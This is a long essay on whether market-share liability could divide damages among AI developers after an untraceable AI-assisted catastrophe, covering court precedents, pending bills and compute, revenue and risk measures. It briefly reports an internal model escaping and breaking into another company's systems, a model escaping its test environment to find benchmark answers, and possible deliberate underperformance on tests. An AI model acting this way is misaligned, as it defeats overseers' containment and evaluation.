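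New Hampshire later won about $236 million from ExxonMobil on this kind of claim. Gasoline from different suppliers mixes in pipelines and storage tanks, so the state could not trace the MTBE in its groundwater to particular companies. A jury set the total damages at about $816 million and held ExxonMobil responsible for 28.94 percent, its share of the market. The state's highest court upheld the award in *New Hampshire v. ExxonMobil* (2015). The contamination was spread over many places, unlike the single epidemic in the opening example, and a large supplier had probably contributed to much of it.

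Another court refused to treat gasoline as fungible because its content of benzene, the harmful ingredient, ranged from zero to 5 percent. The court could have adjusted for benzene content in the same way. Rostron concludes that no clear standard tells judges when to make this adjustment, so they can widen or narrow market-share liability as they see fit.

In *Wheeler v. Raybestos-Manhattan* (1992), mechanics sued the makers of asbestos brake pads. The brand names had worn off the old pads by the time the mechanics removed them and breathed in the dust. The pads contained between 40 and 60 percent asbestos by weight. A California appeals court considered that range narrow enough, and contrasted it with an Ohio case about duct tape, in which the range was 15 to 100 percent. A judge on the same appeals court later argued that any variation should defeat the claim. Plaintiffs who have since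 relied on *Wheeler* have had little success.

The danger of blood-clotting products varied between batches. People with hemophilia need these products to stop bleeding, and in the 1980s many caught HIV from them. In *Smith v. Cutter Biological* (1991), the Supreme Court of Hawaii allowed an infected man to rely on market shares. A federal court in Florida did the same that year because the companies had all used virtually identical methods, even though only some batches contained the virus. A federal court in Idaho disagreed in 1994 and held that clotting products were not fungible.

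Two vaccine cases suggest that the shared method mattered because one company's accident does not make its competitors liable, even if nobody can tell which company had the accident. In one, a woman said she had caught polio from a vaccine because a single unknown company had failed to inactivate the virus properly. A California court refused to divide her damages among all the makers, since the others had sold safe vaccine. In the other, the plaintiff blamed flawed manufacturing and testing that five companies had in common, and a federal court was willing to consider market-share liability.

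### Guns

In MTBE or lead pigment cases, a court can measure a harmful ingredient, but guns have no such ingredient. Their danger to the public depends partly on who ends up with them, and so on how each company sells its guns.

In *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek*, victims of shootings sued gun companies in federal court in New York for selling so carelessly that criminals could easily get their guns. The jury found fifteen companies negligent but awarded damages for only one victim, Stephen Fox. A teenager had shot him with a handgun sold illegally from the trunk of a car. The police never found the gun, but a spent cartridge showed that it was .25 caliber. The jury set the damages at $4 million and divided them according to each company's share of the market for .25 caliber handguns. American Arms had 0.23 percent, Beretta 6.03 percent and Taurus 6.8 percent, so the three together owed about $520,000.

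Judge Jack Weinstein, who had also decided the blasting-cap case, upheld the verdict. He thought that guns were interchangeable to criminals and victims. He had also suggested a more radical theory, under which the cause of each shooting was the whole illegal gun market, which no company could have sustained alone. Every company that carelessly supplied that market would then share responsibility, even when the police knew who had made the gun. This theory would avoid the identification problem and some versions of the substitution problem, because it treats the companies' combined conduct as the cause.

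The federal appeals court asked New York's highest court whether state law allowed the verdict. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), the judges unanimously said no. They rejected the use of market shares and also held that the negligence claims failed on other grounds. Guns were not identical, and the police could often identify the one used in a shooting. More importantly, the companies' marketing had fed the illegal market in different ways and to different extents. Two companies with equal sales might have created very different risks, and the plaintiffs had offered no evidence of how the companies compared. The same court had earlier adopted the broadest of the four DES rules, under which even a company that could prove its innocence had to pay.

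### Shares based on danger

Rostron thinks the New York court was right to reject sales figures but should have considered other ways to divide the damages. On this view, market-share liability is one version of a broader rule, "proportional share liability", under which each company pays according to its contribution to the risk. When the products are not equally dangerous, a court should use whatever evidence of danger it can get. Rostron is a former lawyer at the Brady Center to Prevent Gun Violence and represented plaintiffs or supporting groups in several of the gun cases.

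The simplest method is to multiply each company's sales by the danger of each unit, then divide by the total for all the companies. Suppose one vaccine maker has 30 percent of sales and another has 70 percent, and the larger company's vaccine causes three times as many serious reactions per dose. The smaller company's figure is 30 × 1 = 30, and the larger company's is 70 × 3 = 210. The smaller company then pays 30/240 of the damages, or 12.5 percent, instead of 30 percent. It also has a reason to make its vaccine safer, because fewer reactions per dose would lower its share of the damages. Under pure market shares, a safer vaccine wouldn't change its share.

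Judge William Dreier tried this method in *Shackil v. Lederle Laboratories*, a New Jersey case about a girl whose parents blamed a vaccine for her brain damage. Eli Lilly made its version of the vaccine by a different process and said that it caused fewer injuries. The manufacturers kept records of brain inflammation after vaccination, and Dreier ruled in 1987 that a company could use such data to reduce its share. Neither of the other two judges on the panel endorsed that analysis. The state's highest court reversed the decision in 1989. It worried that liability would threaten the supply of vaccines, and noted that a federal program already compensated injured children. According to Rostron, the court never seriously addressed Dreier's method.

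Rostron would base each gun maker's liability on police records instead of sales. When the police recover a gun during a criminal investigation, they can ask a federal agency to trace it. The agency traced more than 240,000 guns in the 2002 fiscal year, and its database lists the maker and the crime associated with each one. Rifles and shotguns made up more than half of the guns sold in the United States but less than a quarter of those traced. A company that made 10 percent of the traced guns would pay 10 percent of the damages from shootings in which the police never found the gun.

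Critics reply that traced guns are not a random sample. Most crime guns never enter the database, many traced guns come from people who merely possessed them illegally, and the police may be more likely to trace unusual weapons. Rostron answers that courts can use only the records for violent crimes, and that fifty major cities try to trace every crime gun they recover. Even an imperfect sample may still be a better guide to danger than sales are. But the method requires many past injuries in which the gun's maker is known, and it assumes that the unknown cases resemble them.

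Boston proposed using trace data to define market share in its own suit against gun companies. The trial judge rejected the idea in two short paragraphs, saying that no earlier court had defined market share that way and that it was odd to use identified guns in a theory meant for unidentified ones. Lawyers at the American Law Institute conceded in a draft summary of tort law that adjusting shares for risk was attractive in theory, but they warned that even ordinary market-share cases were expensive to run and found almost no court decisions in favor of the adjustment.

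Rostron admits that some claims would fail even with better data. Better data would not help someone injured by one company's isolated mistake, or someone exposed to dozens of different products over a career. It would often not help when nobody knows roughly when the harmful product was made or sold. It also would not show whether the product caused the injury.

### What courts look for

No court has set out a single test for products other than DES, but judges have repeatedly asked whether the case meets these conditions:

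- **Known product:** the plaintiff can prove what kind of product harmed her and lacks only the maker's name.
- **Unavoidable gap in the evidence:** she cannot identify the maker because of the nature of the product or the passage of time.
- **Shared fault:** each defendant acted wrongfully, and the same kind of fault affected all their products.
- **Similar danger:** a unit of the product is about equally dangerous whoever made it, or the court can count a harmful ingredient that is.
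- **Limited period:** she can date the product closely enough for market shares to be meaningful and for uninvolved companies to clear themselves.
- **Usable data:** reliable figures exist from which a court can calculate shares.

Courts disagree most about how similar the products' dangers must be and how limited the period must be. Wisconsin's judges were lenient about both in *Thomas*, but six years later the legislature required identical products and set time limits. It also required that the plaintiff have no other remedy, a condition Thomas could not have met because he had two settlements.

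## Whether AI models meet the courts' conditions

Lior argues for applying market-share liability to AI because the industry is concentrated, its models are similar and the harm can be delayed. A plaintiff who sued four or five of the dominant companies would probably reach most of the market, as *Sindell* requires. As an example of delayed harm, a patient injured by AI-assisted gene editing might fall ill long after the clinic had forgotten which model it used.

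Other scholars have proposed the same doctrine for self-driving cars, with all makers of one type of vehicle sharing the cost of its unavoidable accidents. Lior's moral argument for such proposals is that companies in these industries learn from one another's products and follow the same safety standards, so each is partly responsible when a flawed product reaches the market. This may not persuade courts, because the Supreme Court of California rejected a similar argument based on how DES makers imitated one another. The court made the makers pay because each might have made the pills, and that reasoning depends on facts about the product and the market.

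### Interchangeable models, unequal dangers

In the epidemic case, the attackers could have used any of four published models, and their notes don't show which one they chose. The models are therefore "fungible" in two of the three senses that Rostron found in the case law, because buyers can swap one for another and nobody can tell them apart afterwards. The third sense requires the products to be equally dangerous, which these facts don't establish.

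Models of equal general ability can differ greatly in what they will help a stranger do. Suppose the four models are equally popular, but one refuses nine in ten requests for help with a virus and the others refuse none. If the group picked a model at random and got its answer at the first attempt, the chance that the cautious model supplied it is about 3 percent, although that model's market share is 25 percent. Real attackers would try another model after a refusal, so market share would overstate the cautious developer's part in the harm even further.

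A model's risk also depends on how it is released. A company that hosts its model can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. Once it publishes the weights, users can remove the safety training by training the model further, and the company can't withdraw the model. Some developers don't release their most dangerous models to the public. Ramakrishnan notes that in 2026 Anthropic judged a new model too dangerous for public release.

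This makes AI models more like guns, whose danger depended partly on how each company sold them, than like DES. AI models also have no harmful ingredient that a court could measure, as it could count gallons of the harmful additive in gasoline. And there is no agreed unit for showing that four AI models fall within a range as narrow as the one a California court accepted for asbestos brake pads.

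A court could instead adjust the shares for danger, as Judge Dreier tried to do with vaccines and Rostron proposed for guns. Both methods use records of past injuries in which the maker is known. No comparable record exists of catastrophes caused by AI models, so a court would have to rely on tests and expert estimates. The Wisconsin Supreme Court might have accepted such evidence in 2005, when it held in *Thomas* that fungible products need not be identical, but most courts have been stricter.

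### Whether the victim can find the source

The widow is not to blame for the missing evidence, but courts have also asked why it is missing. For AI, the reason depends on how the model was released. If the group used a hosted model, the widow's lawyers could demand any logs of the conversations in court. Those logs might identify the source, and she could then bring an ordinary claim against one company without relying on market shares.

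Logs could also let a developer clear itself. A company that can show that no user of its service asked about the virus has the equivalent of Oak's proof that it sold only red capsules. It would need complete records and would have to rule out the use of a stolen copy of its model. Companies that host their models and keep good logs would therefore tend to leave the case, while those that published their weights would tend to remain. New York's rule does not allow a company to clear itself with this kind of proof.

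Ramakrishnan argues that the ordinary rules reward developers for choosing the riskier but less traceable form of release. Market-share liability could weaken that incentive, because a developer that published its weights would still owe its share when the evidence was missing.

Ramakrishnan thinks that strict liability would strengthen developers' existing incentive to be hard to trace. In a negligence case, publishing a dangerous model without good reason can itself be evidence of carelessness, so a developer has to weigh that risk against the benefit of being hard to trace. Under strict liability, carelessness doesn't matter, so the developer no longer faces that risk. The argument depends on victims still having to prove which model caused the harm, so it would be much weaker under a rule that combined strict liability with market shares.

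Records can also be used against the company that keeps them. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer that tests its model and writes down the dangers creates evidence that the model can cause harm and that the company knew. Evidence that the company knew can lead to punitive damages. A market-share rule would give developers a reason to keep records of who used their models, as Lior hopes, but they would still have a reason to avoid learning what the models can do.

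### When courts accept weaker proof

Courts have also helped plaintiffs who lack evidence by relaxing the proof of causation once the defendant's negligence was clear, and Ramakrishnan collects examples. If a company fails to warn of a danger, the injured person can rarely prove that she would have read and obeyed a warning, so many courts presume that she would have. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor fell overboard, and the crew noticed he was gone more than five hours after they had last seen him. The captain decided not to attempt a rescue. Nobody could show that a search would have saved the sailor, but the appeals court still made the defendant pay full damages.

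The best-known example is *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which Judge Guido Calabresi let a jury infer causation from negligence that had raised the chance of the accident. Ramakrishnan also explains that juries usually give one general verdict on the whole claim, without separate answers on negligence and causation. A judge who sees strong evidence of negligence can therefore let a case go to the jury even when the evidence of causation is weaker.

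A judge might do this after an attack on a power grid, for example, if the evidence shows only that a careless developer's model may have made the attack possible. Ramakrishnan suspects that strict liability could hurt plaintiffs in such cases, but calls this speculative. The reasoning is that judges who hear no evidence of negligence might insist on better proof of causation.

The plaintiffs in *Gardner* and *Zuchowicz* knew whom to sue, so the same leniency would help the widow only once she had identified the developer. Ramakrishnan's other examples, DES and asbestos, involve many possible makers, and asbestos has mattered far more in practice. But the asbestos cases are a poor guide to the epidemic case, in which only one model helped the attackers. Asbestos workers had often breathed fibers from several companies' products, and each exposure could have contributed to the disease.

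### A market to divide

The limited period that courts look for is easier to establish for AI than it was for lead paint. Models that could help with a particular dangerous task would all have appeared between the release of the first such model and the attack, which might be only months. A developer that released its model after the attack could easily clear itself.

Deciding which products to count is harder. A market of all AI models would include many that could not have helped the attackers, so an expert would have to test which models could complete the missing laboratory steps. The answer might change with each type of harm. Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) that no single liability rule will suit every use of AI, and that courts will need negligence for some uses and product liability or strict liability for others. A single "AI market" would have the same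 problem, because a developer could have a large share of the models capable of a cyberattack and none of those useful for making a virus.

Some of the most serious cases involve models that no one has sold or distributed. Ramakrishnan gives several examples. A thief might steal the weights, an adversary might intercept them on the way to a government laboratory for testing, or a developer might use a model only inside the company. An internal model has already escaped and broken into another company's systems. Ordinary negligence covers these situations, but a court would have no sales from which to calculate a market share.

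Free downloads raise a related problem. Ramakrishnan thinks product liability may cover a published model if the developer released it for commercial advantage, but almost certainly not otherwise. A plaintiff could avoid that distinction by suing for negligence, but the court would still need some measure other than sales, since the developer sold nothing.

### Wrongdoing by every defendant

If the widow sues for negligence under a market-share rule, she must still show that each of the four developers was careless, preferably in the same way. The DES companies had all sold a drug without adequate tests. The closest equivalent would be if all four developers had published capable models without testing whether the models could help someone make a virus. If only one skipped the tests, the other three would have a good defense, as the makers of safe polio vaccine did.

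Developers are likely to contest this point separately, each with its own records. In the suits over dangerous chatbot behavior that Ramakrishnan examined, each developer said it had taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that the behavior was impossible to prevent. OpenAI, for instance, answered a suit over a teenager's suicide by pointing to its testing and published safety results. A plaintiff suing four developers would have to answer each one's account.

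Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. If all four developers followed the same industry safety standard, their models are more likely to be similarly dangerous, but following the standard is evidence that each was careful. Courts have sometimes found a whole industry careless, but that is a harder case to win. If the developers took very different precautions, the widow can more easily prove that the least careful one was negligent, but she will have more trouble showing that the models were alike.

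The doctrine therefore fits a fairly narrow set of cases. The developers would have to publish similar models at around the same time, with the same serious failure of care, and the attackers would have to leave no evidence of which model they used. Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness, but the models would still differ in how dangerous they are.

### "A rival would have built it anyway"

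If the police identify the model the group used, the model's developer can still argue that the attackers would otherwise have used a competitor's. Courts have long dealt with such arguments, although not about AI.

In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), a fire started by sparks from a locomotive joined another fire of unknown origin and destroyed the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so the but-for test, read literally, would have cleared the railway. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held the railway liable for the whole loss, since otherwise two wrongdoers could each escape by blaming the other. The railway might have avoided this liability by proving that the other fire had a natural cause. The American Law Institute's current summary of tort law states the general rule for what lawyers call duplicated causes: if each of several acts alone would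 have been enough to cause the harm at the same time, each counts as a cause.

The epidemic differs from the two fires because only one model took part. It is closer to a textbook example in which one man poisons a traveler and another shoots him before the poison works. The gunman killed him, and the poison is a pre-empted cause, one that would have produced the result if something else had not done so first.

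A test that the legal theorist Richard Wright proposed in 1985 explains this answer. An act is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the harm. In the epidemic, the set includes the attackers, their laboratory and the instructions they got from one model. Without the instructions, the other conditions would not have been enough. The three rival models could have belonged to a similar set, but that set never existed because the attackers never used them. On this view, the only developer that caused the deaths is the one whose model the attackers used.

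The developer's argument is stronger against a negligence claim, because the widow must also prove that the developer's carelessness made a difference to the outcome. The developer can reply that a proper safeguard would only have sent the group to a competitor. If the competitor had been equally careless, the reasoning in *Kingston* suggests that neither should avoid liability by pointing to the other. The argument is much stronger if the same instructions were in any university library, because that source involved no wrongdoing and the model may have added little.

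Even if someone else would have built a similar model, the developer would also need evidence that these particular attackers would have tried another model, that it would have answered them, and that its answers would have been good enough.

The argument might come up again when the court calculates damages. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy falling from a bridge grabbed a live wire and died. New Hampshire's highest court said that the power company should not pay damages for a long life if the fall would have killed or crippled him. But the boy was already falling when he touched the wire, while the widow's husband was in no danger from the rival models until someone misused one. And if a careless competitor's model had caused the epidemic, she would have had a claim against that competitor. Reducing her damages because of a crime that never happened would therefore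 leave her with less than she could have claimed for either crime.

The same point about rivals is stronger before a release than in court afterward. A developer deciding whether to publish can reasonably consider how much its decision changes the total probability of a catastrophe, and the change may be small if three competitors will publish similar models anyway. After an epidemic, a court asks which model actually helped cause it. A developer could therefore owe damages for the deaths even if it was right that holding back would hardly have reduced the risk.

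The defense also has a drawback for the developer, which must argue that its competitors' models would have served the attackers just as well. A plaintiff who cannot identify the model must prove something very similar to obtain market-share liability. A developer that has argued in one court that its safeguards make its model unlike the others will find it awkward to argue in another that the attackers could easily have switched.

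### What pending laws would change

Legislators could avoid some of these difficulties by writing a market-share rule for AI, but the main proposals do not include one. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published two model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. Neither divides liability by market share or by each developer's contribution to the risk.

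The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would classify developing and releasing frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity and impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. Such harm includes any event that kills at least 100 people or seriously injures 500, and property damage above $1 billion within a year. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own. A developer that published its model's weights would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes within five years of the release, including those caused by modified versions.

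Liability would be joint and several among the developers in the model's "chain of development", meaning those that built, modified or released the model or an earlier model on which it was based. A developer that paid could seek contributions from the others according to how much each had contributed to the harm and how close its actions were to the event. These criteria resemble Wisconsin's list of factors, but they apply only among companies that worked on the same chain of models, and the widow faces four separate chains without knowing which one was involved.

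The bill would make it harder to hold all four liable under its own terms, because it exempts everyone outside the chain that caused the harm. She could still sue for ordinary negligence and ask for market-share liability, since the bill leaves existing claims in place. The bill would make developers strictly liable without making it easier to prove which developer was responsible, so it would also preserve the advantage that Ramakrishnan sees in being hard to trace. The five-year rule makes publishing weights more costly only when victims can show whose weights the attackers used.

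The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The plaintiff would have to prove that the model was defective, and the court would consider factors including the developer's testing and safeguards. Liability would be joint and several across the "value chain", which includes developers, distributors and businesses that use the model. Courts would divide the cost among them based partly on how much each contributed to the defect and what each knew about the risks.

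This bill would do more about missing evidence. Developers would have to keep test results, incident reports and logs of model behavior for at least six years after release. If a developer failed to produce these records, the court could presume against it on the matters they would have covered. But the provision would allow this only in deciding whether the model was defective, not whether the attackers had used it. A developer that published its model's weights would also have no logs from the attackers' computers.

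Congress is considering liability rules too. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That rule would fit a model that breaks into a company's network by itself better than one that gives attackers the help they ask for. Neither their account nor the sponsors' earlier announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes dividing liability by market or risk share. The announcement emphasizes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models.

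Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). None of these proposals was law in early December 2026.

The European Union is further ahead with product liability. Its member states have until December 9, 2026, to put a new Product Liability Directive into national law, and the directive will apply to products that companies put on the market after that date. It covers software, including AI, and does not require the injured person to prove that the maker was careless. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could leave out some published models.

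Victims in Europe will still have to prove a defect, their damage and the link between them, but courts can order companies to disclose evidence. A judge must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that it is likely. This presumption could help a victim who knows which developer made an opaque model. It would probably not help the widow, because on her evidence each of the four developers has only a 25 percent chance of being the source. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and the directive contains no market-share rule.

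The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made causation easier to prove in negligence cases, but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for legislation after recent incidents with AI agents, including some that occurred during testing, before the system was on the market.

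## Measuring each developer's share by compute, revenue, usage or estimated risk

To divide liability among AI developers, a court or legislature would need a way to measure each one's share. AI models have no countable unit like the pills in the DES cases, so the main candidates are the computing power a developer uses, its revenue, how much people use its models, and the estimated risk it creates. An auditor could check the compute, revenue or usage figures, but a developer can rank high on any of them without being especially dangerous. Estimated risk is closer to what the courts want to divide, but it is much harder to measure.

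### Three invented developers

Suppose that developers A, B and C make up the whole industry and that a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Share of revenue | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of causing a catastrophe in a year | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Share of total risk | 20% | 10% | 70% |

The yearly chances of a catastrophe add up to about 1 percent, so the expected harm is about $10 billion a year, and C accounts for $7 billion of it. If a catastrophe happens and nobody can tell whose model was involved, C owes $200 billion under a compute rule, $100 billion under a revenue rule and $700 billion under a risk rule. Under the same three rules, A owes $500 billion, $600 billion and $200 billion.

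C is the smallest company by compute and revenue but creates most of the risk, perhaps because it publishes its weights and has few safeguards. Rostron's method for unequal products, which multiplies each company's sales by the danger per unit, would also give C 70 percent if a court used compute instead of sales. Each unit of C's compute carries almost nine times as much risk as a unit of A's.

### Training compute

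Regulators already use training compute as a rough guide to a model's capabilities. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). The European Commission can also consider other criteria, including the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), test results and the number of business users.

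Rough measurements are enough to apply a threshold, because a model far above it would still exceed it if the measurement were off by half. Dividing damages takes more precision, because each percentage point of a $1 trillion loss is $10 billion.

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much compute the largest developers used in December 2025, measured in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The last column below gives each developer's share of the total for the five.

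| Developer | Estimate (millions) | 90% range (millions) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

Epoch AI derived these figures from power disclosures, financial filings and analysts' estimates. Only OpenAI has directly disclosed its capacity over time. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how much of the parent company's compute goes to its frontier lab. If the other four estimates are right, Google DeepMind's share could plausibly be from 18 to 36 percent.

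A court could order the companies to produce better numbers, but it would still have to decide what to count. These totals combine research, training and running models for customers. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for running models. In 2024, most of its research and training compute went to experiments rather than the final training of any model. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* separates research compute from other compute for only three companies, Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A court would also have to count the chips a developer uses rather than the ones it owns, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

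The case for using compute is that larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, which can do more damage. But two models with the same training compute can pose very different risks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to anyone. Mythos is for organizations in those fields that apply for access. If Anthropic offered Mythos to everyone, the risk would rise, but the company's share of training compute would stay the same.

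The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with published weights. In the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A rule that measures share by compute would give Moonshot little or no credit for the difference.

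The older Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3 percent. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training added after the initial run. So a rule that counted only the initial run would treat the two models as equal, although the new one is far better at hacking.

Friedman's formula for sharing unpaid damages would have the same problem, because removing hacking material from the training data needn't change the compute, parameter count or revenue that the formula uses. Friedman also warns that a regulation based on a fixed parameter count could soon miss dangerous models, as new designs achieve the same abilities at smaller sizes, and this is a problem for the formula too.

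Nuclear power offers a precedent for charging by size. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that the US government set the indemnity fee for a nuclear plant by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed number. The only precaution this fee could have encouraged was designing a smaller plant.

Trout would base fees on "effective compute", the number of operations multiplied by a factor for algorithmic efficiency. The adjustment can be large. Moonshot said that new methods made training Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as training its predecessor, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. If two developers perform the same number of operations but one is 2.5 times as efficient, the adjustment changes their shares of the fees from 50% each to 71% for the more efficient developer and 29% for the other.

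Effective compute corrects raw compute's bias in favor of developers with the best methods, but it still can't distinguish Fable from Mythos. A government agency would also have to estimate the efficiency factor, and developers know the most about their own methods and would have a reason to understate how efficient they are. Under either measure, a developer could lower its count by training on a stronger model's answers, which raises the question of who is responsible for copied capabilities.

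### Running the models and counting their users

The compute used to run a model reflects, at least roughly, how widely people use it, while training compute doesn't. This measure may matter for attacks that require thousands of copies working at once. Cloud companies hold much of the data on this compute because they bill for it.

However, the company that runs a model is often not the one that built it. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* discusses whether to count that compute as OpenAI's. Anyone with enough chips can run a model whose weights are published. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five developers in the table together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Some of the rest presumably runs models they published. A rule that counted only the compute a developer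 uses itself would let the developer reduce its share by publishing its weights or licensing its model to a cloud company. Publishing the weights would also make misuse harder to prevent.

Usage figures could in principle include these outside users. A court might count users, conversations or tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). For a downloaded model, the number of downloads may be the only figure available, and one download can serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers.

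Public usage figures are hard to compare. Epoch AI's *AI companies* database records weekly users for some products and monthly users for others. It focuses on each company's main product, so Google's AI search summaries, for example, do not count toward its chatbot's total. Companies could define "separate product" or "active user" to their own advantage.

Usage is also weakly connected to catastrophe. One group with a laboratory could cause an epidemic, while hundreds of millions of people ask for help with homework and email. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) reported that Fable's safeguards, which pass queries on certain sensitive topics to a less capable model, took effect in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Even that figure includes harmless requests, because the company set the safeguards cautiously.

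If a court counted only the suspicious requests, a developer that looked hard for misuse would report more of it than one that hardly looked, and could end up with a larger share because its monitoring was better.

### Revenue

Revenue is the measure closest to ordinary market share, and accountants already audit it. In the DES cases, the Washington Supreme Court preferred counting pills to revenue, since a higher price doesn't make a pill more dangerous. The same objection is stronger for AI, because some of the riskiest models are free to download.

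The choice of base could greatly change how OpenAI and Anthropic divide liability. Anthropic had about 41 percent of the two companies' combined compute in December 2025. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), its annualized revenue at the start of 2026 was $9 billion of the combined $30 billion, or 30 percent. By August, it was $65 billion of $105 billion, or 62 percent. If the two had to split a $1 billion payment, Anthropic would owe $410 million by compute, $300 million by revenue at about the same date, and $620 million by revenue eight months later.

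Part of the change comes from accounting. When customers buy access through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full price as revenue, while OpenAI records only the portion it receives. Contracts can also change the figures. OpenAI used to receive 20 percent of Microsoft's revenue from the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts, but it has received none since a renegotiation in April 2026, even though Microsoft's customers can use the models as before.

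A court would therefore need common accounting rules and a fixed date for measuring revenue. The date of the attack would be a strange choice for a model released two years earlier. The release date would be better, although a model has brought in little revenue by then.

Comparable revenue figures for Google and Meta are harder to find. Epoch AI's database has focused on companies whose main business is AI. A large technology company could also keep its AI revenue low by including its models in products it already sells. Some Chinese developers earn money from AI indirectly, through advertising and cloud services.

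Revenue would probably understate the risk from developers that publish their weights. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, the best model with published weights, made by Z.ai, scored about as high as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. These companies resemble C more than A, though nobody has measured their chance of causing a catastrophe.

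### What tests can supply

Capability tests tell us more about danger than a company's size does. They can show whether a model can find a software flaw or explain a laboratory step, and testers can repeat them with the safeguards on and off. They can also detect changes like Moonshot's, which don't show up in compute figures.

Shares based on test scores depend heavily on the choice of test. In a comparison of seven older models by NIST, the US government's standards institute, two models solved nearly the same proportion of tasks in one set of hacking problems, 65.6 and 66.7 percent. In another set, the first solved 73.5 percent and the second 46.9 percent. If a court divided damages between these two models by score, the first model's share would be about 50 percent on one test and 61 percent on the other.

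Tests can also give misleading results. Constantin recounts that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped its isolated test environment and found a benchmark's answers online. A developer with money at stake might train a model to do badly on the official test while keeping the ability the test is meant to detect.

Even an honest score on a capability test doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe. To estimate that probability, an analyst might multiply the number of serious attacks people attempt with a model each year, the chance that the model supplies the missing help, and the chance that the rest of the plan works. C's 0.7 percent could come from seven attempts, a 10 percent chance of useful help and a 1 percent chance that everything else succeeds. A capability test helps estimate only the second number. Intelligence agencies might know something about the first, and the third depends on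 things like the attackers' skill and how quickly health officials respond.

Small errors in these numbers compound. If each of C's three numbers could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, its yearly risk could be from about 0.09 to 5.6 percent. With A's and B's estimates unchanged, C's share of the damages could range from 23 to 95 percent.

Dividing damages is easier than estimating the risk, though, because it requires only relative risks. If experts overestimate every developer's risk tenfold, the shares stay the same. An unknown that affects all developers equally, such as how quickly health officials respond, therefore cancels out. Experts still have to compare the developers' models, safeguards and methods of release.

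The risk added by publishing a model's weights is especially hard to quantify. The UK's AI Security Institute put models with published weights four to seven months behind the best closed ones, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute still called their growing hacking ability "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A weaker model can therefore be more dangerous than a stronger one, and test scores don't measure how much more.

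### Asking the experts

Tests can't supply all the numbers, so some have to come from judgment. Trout proposes regularly surveying experts, including the developers' own, as part of a mandatory government insurance program. A government agency would estimate how bad each type of disaster would be, and the experts would estimate its probability. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run.

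It is hard to get experts to answer honestly when nobody can check their answers, so Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer it. Experts earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

Suppose 100 experts each say whether C's yearly risk is above 0.5 percent and predict what share of the group will say yes. The average prediction is 25 percent, but 40 percent say yes. An answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual frequency to its predicted frequency, so "yes" scores ln(40/25), or 0.47, and "no" scores ln(60/75), or −0.22. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions.

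This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will expect that view to be more common than the group predicts, and so will expect to earn the most by stating it. This holds only if the expert believes that enough of the others are honest too.

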